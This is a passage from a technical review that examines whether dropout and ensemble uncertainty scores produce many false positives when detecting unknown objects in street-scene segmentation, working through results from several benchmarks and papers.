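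The citation leads to *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a different way to find unknown objects and uses dropout and an ensemble as baselines. Lis and colleagues write that uncertainty-based methods "yield many false positives in irrelevant regions", and they base this claim on their own experiments.

### The 2019 experiment

For the dropout baseline, Lis and colleagues used the Bayesian SegNet of Kendall and colleagues, with the variance of the dropout samples as the outlier score. They do not report the number of passes. Most leading segmentation networks of the time, including PSPNet, had no dropout layers, so for the ensemble baseline they trained PSPNet four times from different random weights and used the variance of the four outputs. Both scores measure only how much the outputs disagree. The two baselines also use different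 networks, so the results cannot show whether dropout or the ensemble works better.

Both networks were trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, because its diverse images should help them generalize to test images that look slightly different. Some domain shift remains, and it may account for part of the high scores on known classes.

Lis and colleagues' own method starts from the labels that the segmentation network predicts. A generative network redraws the street from these labels alone. If the segmentation network has labelled a crate as road, the redrawn image shows bare road where the photograph shows a crate. A redrawn car may also differ in colour from the real one, so subtracting one image from the other would not be enough. Instead, a discrepancy network compares the photograph, the redrawn image and the labels, and marks the differences that matter. To train it without any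 unknown objects, Lis and colleagues gave randomly chosen objects in Cityscapes a wrong class, redrew the images and trained the network to find the altered objects. The discrepancy network thus learns to ignore harmless differences, while the two uncertainty scores are not trained as detectors.

The comparison also includes an older road-specific detector. It is a small autoencoder that learns to reconstruct patches of empty road and gives a high score to patches it reconstructs badly.

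Lis and colleagues used two test sets, Lost & Found and Road Anomaly. They reduced the Lost & Found images to 1,024 by 512 pixels. One evaluation on these images covered nearly the whole image, leaving out the recording car and artefacts at the image edges, and another covered only the road and its obstacles. Road Anomaly consists of 60 photographs they collected online and labelled by hand. These show animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads.

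Their only metric was AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. Malinin and Gales used the same measure in their digit experiment. Here it is applied to pixels, and random guessing again gives 0.50.

| Method | Lost & Found, whole image | Lost & Found, road only | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance (Bayesian SegNet) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble variance (PSPNet) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
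| Road autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Redrawing, labels from Bayesian SegNet | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Redrawing, labels from PSPNet | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Both uncertainty scores did better than chance but worse than the redrawing method on every test. The road autoencoder did better than the uncertainty scores on Lost & Found but worse on Road Anomaly. Lis and colleagues attribute the worse result to road textures unlike those in Cityscapes.

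### What the AUROC figures say about false positives

A low AUROC means that a score separates outliers from ordinary pixels poorly, but it does not measure how many ordinary pixels a detector would flag. Two invented score maps, both with an AUROC of 0.70, illustrate this.

| Invented score map | False positive rate at 70% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of ordinary pixels score above every outlier, the rest below every outlier | 30% | 30% |
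| 30% of outlier pixels score below every ordinary pixel, the rest above every ordinary pixel | 0% | 100% |

The errors come from ordinary pixels that score too high in the top row and from outliers that score too low in the bottom row. In the bottom row, a detector set to 70% recall produces no false positives. Dropout's AUROC of 0.70 on Road Anomaly is consistent with either case or a mixture of the two.

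Di Biase and colleagues themselves consider this kind of metric unsuitable when outliers are rare. For example, in their results, an improved version of the redrawing method had an AUROC of 0.93 on Lost & Found but an AP of only 5.7% on the Fishyscapes version of the dataset.

The road-only test keeps the obstacles and removes the ordinary pixels outside the road, so comparing it with the whole-image test gives some indication of where the errors are. If the figures pool the pixels of all images, the whole-image AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC against road pixels and the AUROC against everything else. The ensemble scored 0.67 on the whole image and 0.57 on the road, so its AUROC against buildings, vegetation and other scenery must have been above 0.67. If road made up 30% of the ordinary pixels, for example, it would have been about 0.71. The ensemble therefore separated obstacles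 from this scenery better than from the road. For dropout, the difference was small and in the other direction.

This fits poorly with the idea that high scores in the background are the main problem. Most class borders also lie outside the road area or along its edge, so if borders were to blame, removing them should have improved both scores considerably. A more plausible reason is that many obstacles had low variance because all four networks confidently labelled them as road. In an example Lis and colleagues use to explain their method, the obstacles do disappear in the predicted labels. The AUROC figures cannot confirm this, because they do not give the scores of obstacles and road separately.

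The labels also affect the figures. The original Lost & Found annotations cover only the obstacles and, coarsely, the road, so any other strange object counts as ordinary. Lis and colleagues note that some of their own method's false positives were valid finds, such as a garbage bin. Some false positives from the uncertainty scores may have been valid too. Children and bicycles, which are labelled as hazards in the original annotations, could also have lowered the uncertainty scores' results, because a network that confidently and correctly recognises a child has low uncertainty there. Road Anomaly's labels are inconsistent. Di Biase and colleagues describe a rock on the road labelled as an anomaly while a similar rock beside the road counts as ordinary, and they left the dataset out of their main experiments partly for this reason.

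### What the example images show

The direct evidence for false positives is in the score maps that Lis and colleagues print beside the photographs. They write that uncertainty-based methods "tend to be distracted by the background". They say that dropout, in a Lost & Found example, gives high uncertainty in irrelevant regions and fails to localise the obstacles. They also observed that, in general, uncertain regions tend not to coincide with unknown objects. They state that their own method produces far fewer false positives than the baselines, but they give no counts for either.

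Example images are good evidence of where a method goes wrong and what kind of error it makes. A single map with a bright patch on an ordinary building shows that the score can be high on a building, and a reader can check the patch against the photograph. The maps could also help explain the errors, since high scores along thin lines suggest borders and high scores across whole surfaces suggest unfamiliar appearance. But Lis and colleagues do not sort the errors this way, and "irrelevant regions" could refer to either kind.

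A few chosen images cannot show how often the errors occur. The paper and its supplement contain about a dozen uncertainty maps, about half from dropout and half from the ensemble. If six images drawn at random all had large false positives, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 61% of all such images have them (0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05). This calculation does not apply to images that authors pick to illustrate a point. Even if only one in ten of the 60 Road Anomaly photographs had the problem, the paper would still have six to use as examples.

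How bright a region looks in a score map also depends on the colour scale, and a detector might set its threshold above or below that brightness. Neither the maps nor the AUROC figures give a false-positive rate. The maps show false alarms on only a few images, and the AUROC figures, though they cover all the test images, don't show how many false positives there are.

Lis and colleagues also show errors of their own method, which makes their account more credible. In the supplement, the method marks a fence and a dark sky as unexpected because they look different from those in the training data. It also misses animals that the segmentation network labels as people. In the conclusion, they admit that the method still produces some false positives, which would be a distraction in real driving. Methods that don't use uncertainty scores can therefore also flag known classes that look unusual.

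### How much of the later claim the experiment supports

The 2019 work supports the claim that uncertain areas and real anomalies often don't match. Its authors observed the mismatch directly, and the low AUROC values on two datasets are consistent with it. The work also supports the claim that dropout produces false positives. But "many" is the authors' judgement from looking at score maps, and they give no number to compare with another method's.

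The paper by Lis and colleagues provides no support for the claim that dropout eases the border problem. It does not compare dropout with the entropy of a single network, which the claim would require, and it does not discuss class borders in the uncertainty maps.

Di Biase and colleagues also generalize further than the experiment allows. They describe Bayesian networks with dropout in general, but the experiment tested only one score on one such network, a design from 2015. Mutual information on a newer network might do better or worse. They also leave out ensembles, although Lis and colleagues made the same complaint about those.

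In their introduction, Di Biase and colleagues cite the same work, along with Fishyscapes, for the claim that uncertainty methods miss many unexpected objects. The low AUROC values fit this claim at least as well as the claim about false positives. Di Biase and colleagues' own examples of failures involve the softmax entropy of a single network, so they add no evidence about dropout.

### Missing context as a proposed cause

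In the 2023 workshop paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier repeat, almost word for word, Di Biase and colleagues' claim that Bayesian segmentation methods are prone to false positives and mismatches. They add that a lack of information on semantic structures and contexts causes the problem, and cite two works.

Arnez and colleagues join a claim about false positives from one source to an explanation from another. The claim comes from Di Biase and colleagues, who do not give missing structure and context as the cause. That explanation comes from *Synthesize then Compare* by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who make a different argument. They point out that softmax and dropout scores were developed mainly for classifying small images and lack information about structure and context when applied to segmentation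 pixel by pixel. They do not mention false positives there, and they offer no test of the remark.

The explanation is partly plausible. Variance, entropy and mutual information use only the outputs at one pixel, so they cannot distinguish a high score on a thin line along a kerb from one in a group shaped like an animal. A detector that also used neighbouring pixels could discard the line and keep the animal. But the segmentation network already uses context, since its output at each pixel depends on the surrounding image. Missing context in the formulas can explain why a detector fails to correct a high score, but not why the score was high.

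A result from Xia and colleagues also complicates the explanation, because they use a simple score that doesn't use context to remove false positives from a method that does. Like Lis and colleagues, they redraw the image from its predicted labels, which draws on the layout of the whole scene. Their method still produced false positives, which they attribute to flaws in the redrawn images. To remove these, they use the segmentation network's maximum softmax probability. Wherever it is above a threshold, they replace the score from the comparison with one minus that probability. A pixel labeled with 99% confidence then gets a score of 0.01, however badly the redrawn image matches the photograph.

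The experiment by Arnez and colleagues does not test the cause either. They trained a segmentation network on Woodscape, a set of street images from fisheye cameras, and used it to tell clean images from those taken through a dirty lens. The method classified whole images, so there were no false-positive pixels to count. They ran the relevant part of the network 32 times with dropout and measured the entropy of its latent variables, the internal numbers from which the network generates alternative segmentations. A classifier then learned from 140 clean and 140 dirty images which entropies are typical of each.

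On 120 further images, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.946 and a false positive rate of 16% at the threshold for 90% recall. A distance measure computed from the same latent variables reached 0.769 and 50%. This is promising for internal uncertainty, but Arnez and colleagues did not compare it with the uncertainty of the network's output, which they say fails. To test their explanation, they would have needed to keep the network and its outputs fixed and change only whether the score uses the surrounding pixels.

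Arnez and colleagues offer a separate argument about dropout that may matter more. Neighbouring units in an image network carry closely related information, so switching off scattered single units removes little of it. The network's repeated passes can then agree too much, even on an unknown object. They therefore switched off whole blocks of neighbouring units. If they are right, ordinary dropout gives some outliers scores that are too low, which adds false positives at high recall.

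### Unfamiliar scenery in the Fishyscapes examples

Blum and colleagues also report many false positives from inspecting example score maps, and they are more specific that these occur where a scene looks different from Cityscapes. They give this as one reason why most of the methods they tested did clearly worse on the Lost & Found images than on Cityscapes images with pasted-in objects. The other reason they give is that many of the real obstacles are very small.

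Known classes that look unfamiliar would be expected to produce this pattern, but Blum and colleagues name only one method that shows it, the void classifier, which is the network with an extra output trained on void pixels. They introduce it with "e.g.", so they may have seen the same in other methods. The printed examples cover only the three best methods on each dataset. By AP, these should include the network with Monte Carlo dropout on Lost & Found, yet they do not mention it in the remark. Citing this passage as evidence against dropout or ensembles goes beyond what it states.

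Blum and colleagues add that the false positives coincide with wrong labels from the standard segmentation network. A high score there may correctly indicate a wrong label, even though no unknown object is present.

They single out Dirichlet DeepLab, a segmentation version of the Prior Network, for praise. In the examples, it seemed to distinguish real anomalies from scenery that merely looked new, which they take as support for modelling distributional uncertainty separately. Its AP on these images was the highest of all the methods, but its FPR95 was 47%, worse than that of the dropout network. Readers could judge its highest scores fairly well from the maps, but they could not see that catching 95% of the outlier pixels would mean flagging almost half of the ordinary ones.

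## Public benchmarks: how many false positives were counted

Unlike example images, benchmarks can show how common false alarms are, because they score every image in a test set against the same labels. Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) both compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ordinary softmax baseline on street scenes, and the second also included an ensemble. Dropout usually ranks outliers better than the baseline, but at high recall it still flags a large share of ordinary pixels as outliers. The ensemble in SegmentMeIfYouCan did so badly that its results conflict with those of other studies.

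### Dropout against softmax on Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues made most of their test images by pasting objects into street scenes. For Fishyscapes Static, they cut cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects out of a general photo collection and placed them at random sizes and positions in 1,000 Cityscapes images. They also added artificial fog to some of the backgrounds so that nobody could find the objects by comparing an image with its published original. Fishyscapes Web works the same way with objects from the internet, which they planned to replace every three months.

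The third part consists of 275 real photographs from Lost & Found. Blum and colleagues added labels for the scene beyond the road, so a high score on a hedge or a house now counts as a false positive.

They scored the dropout network by mutual information and the ordinary network by the entropy of its single softmax output. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | AP of a random score | Softmax entropy, AP | Softmax entropy, FPR95 | Dropout, AP | Dropout, FPR95 |
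|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found | 0.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| Static | 2.5 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 48.7 | 15.5 |
| Web, March 2019 | 2.6 | 23.6 | 33.4 | 52.1 | 15.9 |
| Web, June 2019 | 2.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 | 54.7 | 15.3 |

Dropout did better than softmax entropy on every test set and by both measures. Static contains about 40 in-distribution pixels for each outlier pixel, so at 95% recall softmax entropy produces about 17 false-positive pixels for every true positive, and dropout produces between six and seven. On Lost & Found, the improvement is proportionally much smaller, from roughly 160 false-positive pixels per true positive to roughly 130.

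Dropout's FPR95 is 15.5% on Static and 38.5% on Lost & Found. The rarity of the obstacles cannot explain this difference, because a false positive rate does not depend on the share of outliers. Either the ordinary pixels in the real photographs score higher or the obstacles score lower, and both are plausible. The backgrounds in Static come from Cityscapes, so apart from the fog they look like the training images, unlike those in Lost & Found. Pasted objects may also have unnatural edges that make them easier to detect than small real obstacles. Blum and colleagues included real photographs partly to expose methods that detect the editing rather than the object.

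The comparison is also weakened by the use of different networks for the two scores. Blum and colleagues used a published network for the softmax score. For dropout, they trained a somewhat smaller version, starting from weights learned on general photographs. On Cityscapes, the mean overlap between predicted and true segments (mIoU) was 80.3% for the published network and 73.8% for the dropout network. They present this loss as a result of the special training that the better detectors need. But the smaller network and the new training run may account for part of it, so the 6.5-point difference does not isolate the effect of dropout.

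It is also unclear how much of the better detection comes from dropout, because the comparison changes both the network and the formula. Blum and colleagues do not report outlier results for the dropout network's predictive entropy, or for the same network with dropout switched off. The better detection is not due to higher accuracy, since the dropout network was the less accurate of the two.

### How rare outliers turn a moderate rate into a flood

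Chan and colleagues later tested their own set of methods on the public validation part of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has 100 images. Of the pixels in these images, 0.23% are outliers, 81.13% are in-distribution, and the rest are void. Dropout, again scored by mutual information, had an AP of 14.4% and an FPR95 of 47.8%.

Per 100 pixels of image, the number of flagged pixels at 95% recall is

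false positives = 81.13 × 0.478 = 38.8

true positives = 0.23 × 0.95 = 0.22

That is about 177 false pixels for every true one, or a precision of 0.56%. The figures below come from the same calculation for other methods on these images. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods. It measures how far a pixel's internal features are from the average features of the nearest known class.

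| Method | FPR95 | False pixels per true pixel | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 8.7% | 32 | 3.0% |
| Maximum softmax | 40.5% | 150 | 0.7% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 47.8% | 177 | 0.6% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 90.4% | 336 | 0.3% |

Even the best of these detectors would be wrong about 97% of the pixels it flags. For half of the flagged pixels to be outliers, false positives must not outnumber true positives, which limits the false positive rate to 0.2185 / 81.13, or about 0.27%. Dropout's rate is almost 180 times that. A precision of 10% would still require a rate of 2.4%, and a precision of 90% would require 0.03%.

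In an image of Cityscapes size, a false-positive rate of 0.27% amounts to about 4,600 pixels. The border strip in the earlier example had 50,000 pixels, so at this recall, high scores on borders alone could make most of the flagged pixels wrong.

Reaching 95% recall requires a low threshold, and a higher one flags fewer ordinary pixels. With the threshold that maximises the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the F1 score), dropout reaches an F1 of 20% on these images. Precision and recall must then both be at least 11%, because if either were lower, the other would have to exceed 100%. Dropout's precision at this threshold is therefore at least 20 times its precision at 95% recall, but its recall is lower, as the region counts show.

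### False regions per image

Two choices in SegmentMeIfYouCan make its region counts favour the detectors. The paper counts regions at the threshold with the best F1, chosen separately for each method using the labels of the whole test set. A car on the road has no such labels, so a real detector would probably have a worse threshold. Chan and colleagues also set the minimum size of a flagged region, 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 on RoadObstacle21, knowing the size of the smallest real objects.

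Chan and colleagues count a real object as found if it overlaps enough with the flagged regions that touch it. They divide the area of the overlap by the area of the union, and the result must exceed a threshold τ, which is 0.5 in all the counts below. The union excludes flagged pixels that lie on other real objects, so a single flagged region can cover two neighbouring obstacles without a penalty.

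A detector can therefore miss an object and raise a false alarm with the same region. Suppose an object has 1,000 pixels and the flagged region covers all of them and 1,500 pixels of road. The overlap is 1,000 of 2,500 pixels, or 40%, so the object counts as missed. Outlier pixels also make up only 40% of the region, so the region counts as false. If the detector had flagged only 400 pixels inside the object, the object would still count as missed, but there would be no false region.

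Such partly correct regions are uncommon. Of dropout's 1,391 false regions on RoadAnomaly21, 1,320 remain false at τ = 0.25, meaning at least three quarters of each one's area is ordinary scenery. On RoadObstacle21, 2,782 of 2,784 remain false at the same τ.

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images with 262 real regions, and RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 388.

| Dataset and score | AP | FPR95 | False regions | False regions per image | Real regions found |
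|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21, maximum softmax | 28.0% | 72.0% | 714 | 7.1 | 29 (11%) |
| RoadAnomaly21, dropout | 28.9% | 69.5% | 1,391 | 13.9 | 37 (14%) |
| RoadAnomaly21, ensemble | 17.7% | 91.1% | 1,511 | 15.1 | 29 (11%) |
| RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 1,503 | 4.6 | 62 (16%) |
| RoadObstacle21, dropout | 3.7% | 50.6% | 2,784 | 8.5 | 13 (3%) |
| RoadObstacle21, ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 3,768 | 11.5 | 23 (6%) |

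These numbers are solid evidence for the old complaint that uncertainty estimates produce many false positives. On RoadAnomaly21, dropout produced about 38 false positives for each object it found. On RoadObstacle21, which evaluates only the road area, it produced more than 200 per object found.

On RoadAnomaly21, dropout does slightly better than the softmax baseline on the pixel measures, AP and FPR95, but it produces nearly twice as many false regions. One possible reason is that its false pixels are spread over more separate patches. The two methods may also have different levels of recall, since each uses its own best threshold.

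Lis and colleagues claimed that their redrawing method produces far fewer false positives than uncertainty scores, but they did not count them. Chan and colleagues tested the method on RoadAnomaly21, about a third of which comes from the original Road Anomaly photographs. It produced 1,225 false regions, only 12% fewer than dropout, but it found 109 real regions to dropout's 37. Its pixel-level false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) was 25.9%. On RoadObstacle21, it produced 773 false regions to dropout's 2,784. The claim holds for pixels at high recall and for the road surface, but it is weak for the number of false regions in full street scenes.

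A low number of false regions can also mean that a detector hardly responds to anything. On the Fishyscapes validation images, dropout produced 120 false regions, or 1.2 per image, and found 5 of the 165 obstacles. Maximum softmax produced 199 false regions and found 1 obstacle. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, the ensemble produced 8 false regions and found 1 of the 45 obstacles. Its FPR95 on those images was 98.3%, worse than the 95% expected from a random score.

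Chan and colleagues also used 1,043 images from the original Lost & Found test set, excluding those with people or bicycles as hazards and keeping the original labels for road and obstacles. Dropout produced 1,641 false regions and found 256 of 1,709 obstacles, or 6.4 false regions per obstacle found. Maximum softmax produced 602 false regions and found 134 obstacles, or 4.5 per obstacle found. Both ratios are far lower than on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute the better results on Lost & Found to its limited variety of road surfaces.

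FPR95 on these road-only images was 36.0% for dropout and 33.2% for softmax. On the Fishyscapes validation images, where buildings and vegetation also count, it was 47.8% for dropout and 40.5% for softmax. This suggests that scenery beside the road adds false positives, but the two sets contain different photographs, which may also explain part of the increase.

### The network behind the score

Dropout looks much worse than softmax on RoadObstacle21, but here too the scores come from different networks. Maximum softmax ran on a DeepLabv3+ network with an mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Dropout ran on an older variant, for which Chan and colleagues list 80.3%. Blum and colleagues gave that figure for their ordinary network and measured 73.8% for the version with dropout, so the true difference in mIoU may be larger than the listed figures suggest.

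Chan and colleagues note that dropout, the void classifier and learned embedding density had a lower AP than maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21 but a higher one on RoadAnomaly21. Learned embedding density estimates how common a pixel's internal features are in the training data. Chan and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but these three were the only methods that ran on the older network. Their APs on RoadObstacle21 were 3.7%, 9.2% and 0.8%, while every method that ran on the stronger network scored at least 15.7%.

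The older network may perform worse on unfamiliar road surfaces, in which case any score computed from it would produce more false positives there. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from an effect of dropout without results for the softmax score on the older network or for dropout on the stronger one. Dropout's higher AP on both sets of Lost & Found images is somewhat more informative, because dropout achieved it despite using the weaker network.

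### One threshold for several road surfaces

The photographs in RoadObstacle21 show seven kinds of road. Chan and colleagues report the AP separately for each, in percent.

| Road | Images | Maximum softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked, surrounded by snow | 40 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 34.3 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 21.7 | 5.6 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 27.9 | 33.4 |
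| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brick | 39 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| All images together | 327 | 15.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The ensemble's AP for all images together is lower than its AP on six of the seven surfaces. The average AP over the surfaces, weighted by the number of images, is about 14% for the ensemble, 11% for dropout and 29% for softmax. AP drops a great deal for all three methods when a single ranking covers all the images, and it drops the most for the ensemble.

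This happens when ordinary road of one kind scores higher than obstacles on another. In an invented example, obstacles on dry road score 0.3 and the dry road scores 0.1, while obstacles on wet road score 0.9 and the wet road scores 0.5. On each surface alone, the ranking is perfect and AP is 100%. When the two are pooled, with equal numbers of images and 300 road pixels per obstacle pixel, all of the wet road ranks above the obstacles on dry road, so AP drops to about 50%. FPR95 rises from 0% to 50%, because any threshold low enough to catch the dry-road obstacles also flags all of the wet road.

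The real figures fit this pattern. Chan and colleagues write that cracks and leaves may trigger false positives, and that a gravel or wet surface may differ enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly. The results are the clearest evidence in either benchmark that known classes cause false positives when they look unfamiliar, since every in-distribution pixel in this dataset is road. The evidence is still indirect, because obstacles and lighting also vary between surfaces, and AP does not show whether the road scored high or the obstacles scored low.

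The table also suggests that adjusting the detector's threshold to the surface would avoid some of these errors, but not on the wet road in sunlight or the motorway. There, both uncertainty scores have an AP of about 1% or less even when each surface is ranked separately.

### An ensemble no better than chance

The ensemble's AP on the Fishyscapes validation images was 0.3%. Outliers make up 0.28% of the scored pixels, so a random score would do about as well. On RoadAnomaly21, the ensemble's AP was 17.7%, compared with a chance level of 14.4%. Its best F1 there was 27.8%, while flagging every pixel would give 25.2%. Its FPR95 was high for both types of object, at 91% on photographs with only animals and 90% on those with only vehicles.

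Galesso and colleagues, by contrast, call ensembles a "simple and almost infallible way" to improve uncertainty scores, and their 2022 experiments on two datasets support this. StreetHazards consists of computer-generated street scenes, with 250 different unknown objects in 1,500 test images. BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from BDD100K. Its training set excludes all images with motorcycles, bicycles or trains, so these three classes serve as the outliers.

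Each ensemble had five networks, and the single network for comparison was the member with the median AP. The results below, in percent, use predictive entropy as the score.

| Dataset and network design | Single network, AP | Single network, FPR95 | Ensemble, AP | Ensemble, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, DeepLabV3 | 11.9 | 22.1 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| StreetHazards, PSPNet | 12.3 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
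| BDD-Anomaly, DeepLabV3 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 19.3 |
| BDD-Anomaly, PSPNet | 9.9 | 21.7 | 12.3 | 18.8 |

Galesso and colleagues also tried the maximum softmax probability and the max logit. The ensemble had higher AP and lower FPR95 in all twelve comparisons, but the gains were small, at 0.6 to 2.4 points for AP and 0.9 to 2.9 points for FPR95. On BDD-Anomaly, the largest reduction in FPR95 only lowers the number of false pixels for every true one from 22 to about 19.

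Part of these gains may come from the training data. Each member trained on a random 67% of the images, as did the single network used for comparison. Five such samples together contain about 99.6% of the images (1 − 0.33⁵), so a single network trained on the full set might have closed some of the gap.

*Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on a smaller version of BDD-Anomaly. The maximum softmax probability of a single network had an AP of 5.4% and an FPR95 of 27.7%. An ensemble did better, with an AP of 6.0%, an FPR95 of 25.0%, and an mIoU of 57.6% against the single network's 52.8%. Dropout did slightly worse than the single network, with an AP of 5.0%, an FPR95 of 29.3% and an mIoU of 49.5%. Galesso and colleagues mention that the team that built StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly had also found dropout worse than scores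 taken directly from an ordinary network.

The choice of score may explain the conflict. Chan and colleagues scored their ensemble by mutual information, while Galesso and colleagues used scores that also include uncertainty shared by all members. In Xia and Bouganis's image classification tests, mutual information likewise did far worse than predictive entropy.

But the score alone is unlikely to explain a result at chance level. Chan and colleagues also scored dropout by mutual information, and dropout had an AP of 14.4% on the Fishyscapes validation images, about 50 times that of the ensemble. Their equation for both methods adds the average entropy instead of subtracting it, as in the Fishyscapes paper. If their code did the same, the score would behave much like ordinary entropy, and a chance-level result would be harder to explain.

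The test images do not explain the ensemble's results either. The RoadAnomaly21 images come from all over the world and are hard for most methods, but the ensemble did no better on the Lost & Found images, which come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

The remaining possible explanation is how the ensemble was built. Chan and colleagues describe it briefly as several networks with the same design but different starting weights. They leave it out of their table of networks and don't report how many members it has or how well those members segment images. If the members were poorly trained or nearly identical, their disagreement would carry little information about unknown objects.

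Without the step that discards small regions, the ensemble produced 1,528,861 false regions on RoadAnomaly21, or more than 15,000 per image, and hundreds of thousands on each of the other datasets. A few networks whose outputs differ only by chance would be expected to produce such noisy score maps. But a small number of well-trained networks can also give a noisy estimate of disagreement, so the noise doesn't prove that the ensemble's members were at fault.

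The other unfiltered counts on RoadAnomaly21 need some caution. Without the filter, dropout still has exactly 1,391 false regions, and maximum softmax has 713 instead of 714. Keeping more regions cannot alone reduce the number of false ones, so some other step must also have differed. The discrepancy of one region is small compared with the ensemble's increase from 1,511 to 1.5 million.

The most direct test would be to compute the same ensemble's predictive entropy on the same images. A large improvement would suggest that mutual information caused the poor scores, and a result near chance would suggest that the networks did. Until then, the SegmentMeIfYouCan figures are evidence about one poorly documented ensemble scored in one way. The positive results from 2022 are better documented and come from two groups, but they show small gains over an ordinary network, and their false positive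 rates are still not low.

### Bad weather and poor light

Franchi and colleagues also tested how weather affects the scores. They used MUAD, a set of computer-generated street scenes whose training images show no bad weather. The test images show normal, mildly bad and very bad weather, and all of them contain unknown objects. They report the false positive rates below, presumably at 95% recall as in their other experiment.

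| Method | Normal weather | Mildly bad weather | Very bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 39.4% | 67.5% | 75.5% |
| Dropout | 45.8% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Ensemble | 37.6% | 64.3% | 72.1% |

For every method, the rate rises by more than 20 percentage points between normal and very bad weather. Segmentation also gets much worse, with the single network's mIoU falling from 57% to 19%, so the networks probably mislabelled many of the high-scoring pixels even though these belonged to known classes.

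Dropout had the highest false positive rate in normal weather and the lowest in bad weather. Its AP was lower than the softmax baseline's in normal weather (22.3% against 26.0%) but higher in mildly bad weather (15.5% against 11.9%). Results from normal weather alone would understate dropout's performance relative to softmax. Rain or snow changes both the unknown objects and the road in an image, so the rates do not show which of these changed dropout's ranking.

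Chan and colleagues also tested the methods on a dataset for finding small obstacles with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They used only the camera images, many of which are dark or blurred because the dataset's makers wanted to show what LiDAR adds. FPR95 was 82.2% for dropout and 57.1% for maximum softmax. At each method's best threshold, dropout produced 1,407 false regions in 491 images and found 3 of 1,203 obstacles, while softmax produced 1,653 false regions and found 1. Many of these obstacles are barely visible in the images, so a detector has to flag most of the road to catch 95% of their pixels.

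## Tests against segmentation errors: when a false outlier flag is a correct warning

A false positive in an outlier benchmark may still be a useful warning. Suppose a network labels part of a snow-covered road as building, with high uncertainty. Flagging those pixels as outliers is a mistake because road is a known class, but the flag is still a correct warning that the label is unreliable. The main defence of uncertainty estimates against their false-positive counts treats the estimates as error detectors, which look for mislabelled pixels, whatever the cause.

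### How the two tests judge the same flag

The table shows how each test judges a flagged pixel.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | False positive in both tests | False positive in the outlier test, true positive in the error test |
| Unknown object | Impossible, since no class fits | True positive in the outlier test, usually excluded from the error test |

Segmentation error tests usually leave out unknown objects because the ground-truth labels mark them as void. The difference from outlier tests is therefore in how they score flags on known objects that the model mislabels, and there can be many of these. An outlier test counts such a flag as a false positive, while an error test counts it as a correct warning.

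| Pixels | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known object, correct label | 947,000 | 38,000 |
| Known object, wrong label | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Unknown object | 3,000 | 1,500 |

In the outlier test, 1,500 of the 79,500 flagged pixels lie on unknown objects, a precision of 1.9%. The error test excludes those objects, and 40,000 of the remaining 78,000 flagged pixels are segmentation errors, a precision of 51%. Both tests use the same score map and threshold.

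Even a perfect error detector would do badly as an outlier detector here. It would flag all 53,000 mislabeled pixels, only 5.7% of which are outliers. A perfect outlier detector would miss all 50,000 errors on known objects. Good results in one test are therefore weak evidence that a method will do well in the other.

### Accurate, certain and the missing fourth measure

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, start from the idea that a model should be accurate wherever it is confident. They slide a small square window across the image, because uncertain regions usually cover several neighbouring pixels. A window counts as accurate if the share of correctly labelled pixels in it exceeds one threshold, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds another. They suggest setting the uncertainty threshold to the average uncertainty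 over a validation set, or to a value between the lowest and highest found there.

This gives four counts: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). The first two measures are

accurate given certain = AC / (AC + IC)

uncertain given inaccurate = IU / (IU + IC)

The combined measure, PAvPU, is the share of all windows that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) also uses it for segmentation:

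PAvPU = (AC + IU) / (AC + AU + IC + IU)

If AC is 800, AU is 100, IC is 30 and IU is 70, then accurate given certain is 96%, uncertain given inaccurate is 70%, and PAvPU is 87%. But testing the defence requires the share of uncertain windows that are inaccurate, IU / (IU + AU), which is not one of these three measures. In this example it is 70 of 170, or 41%.

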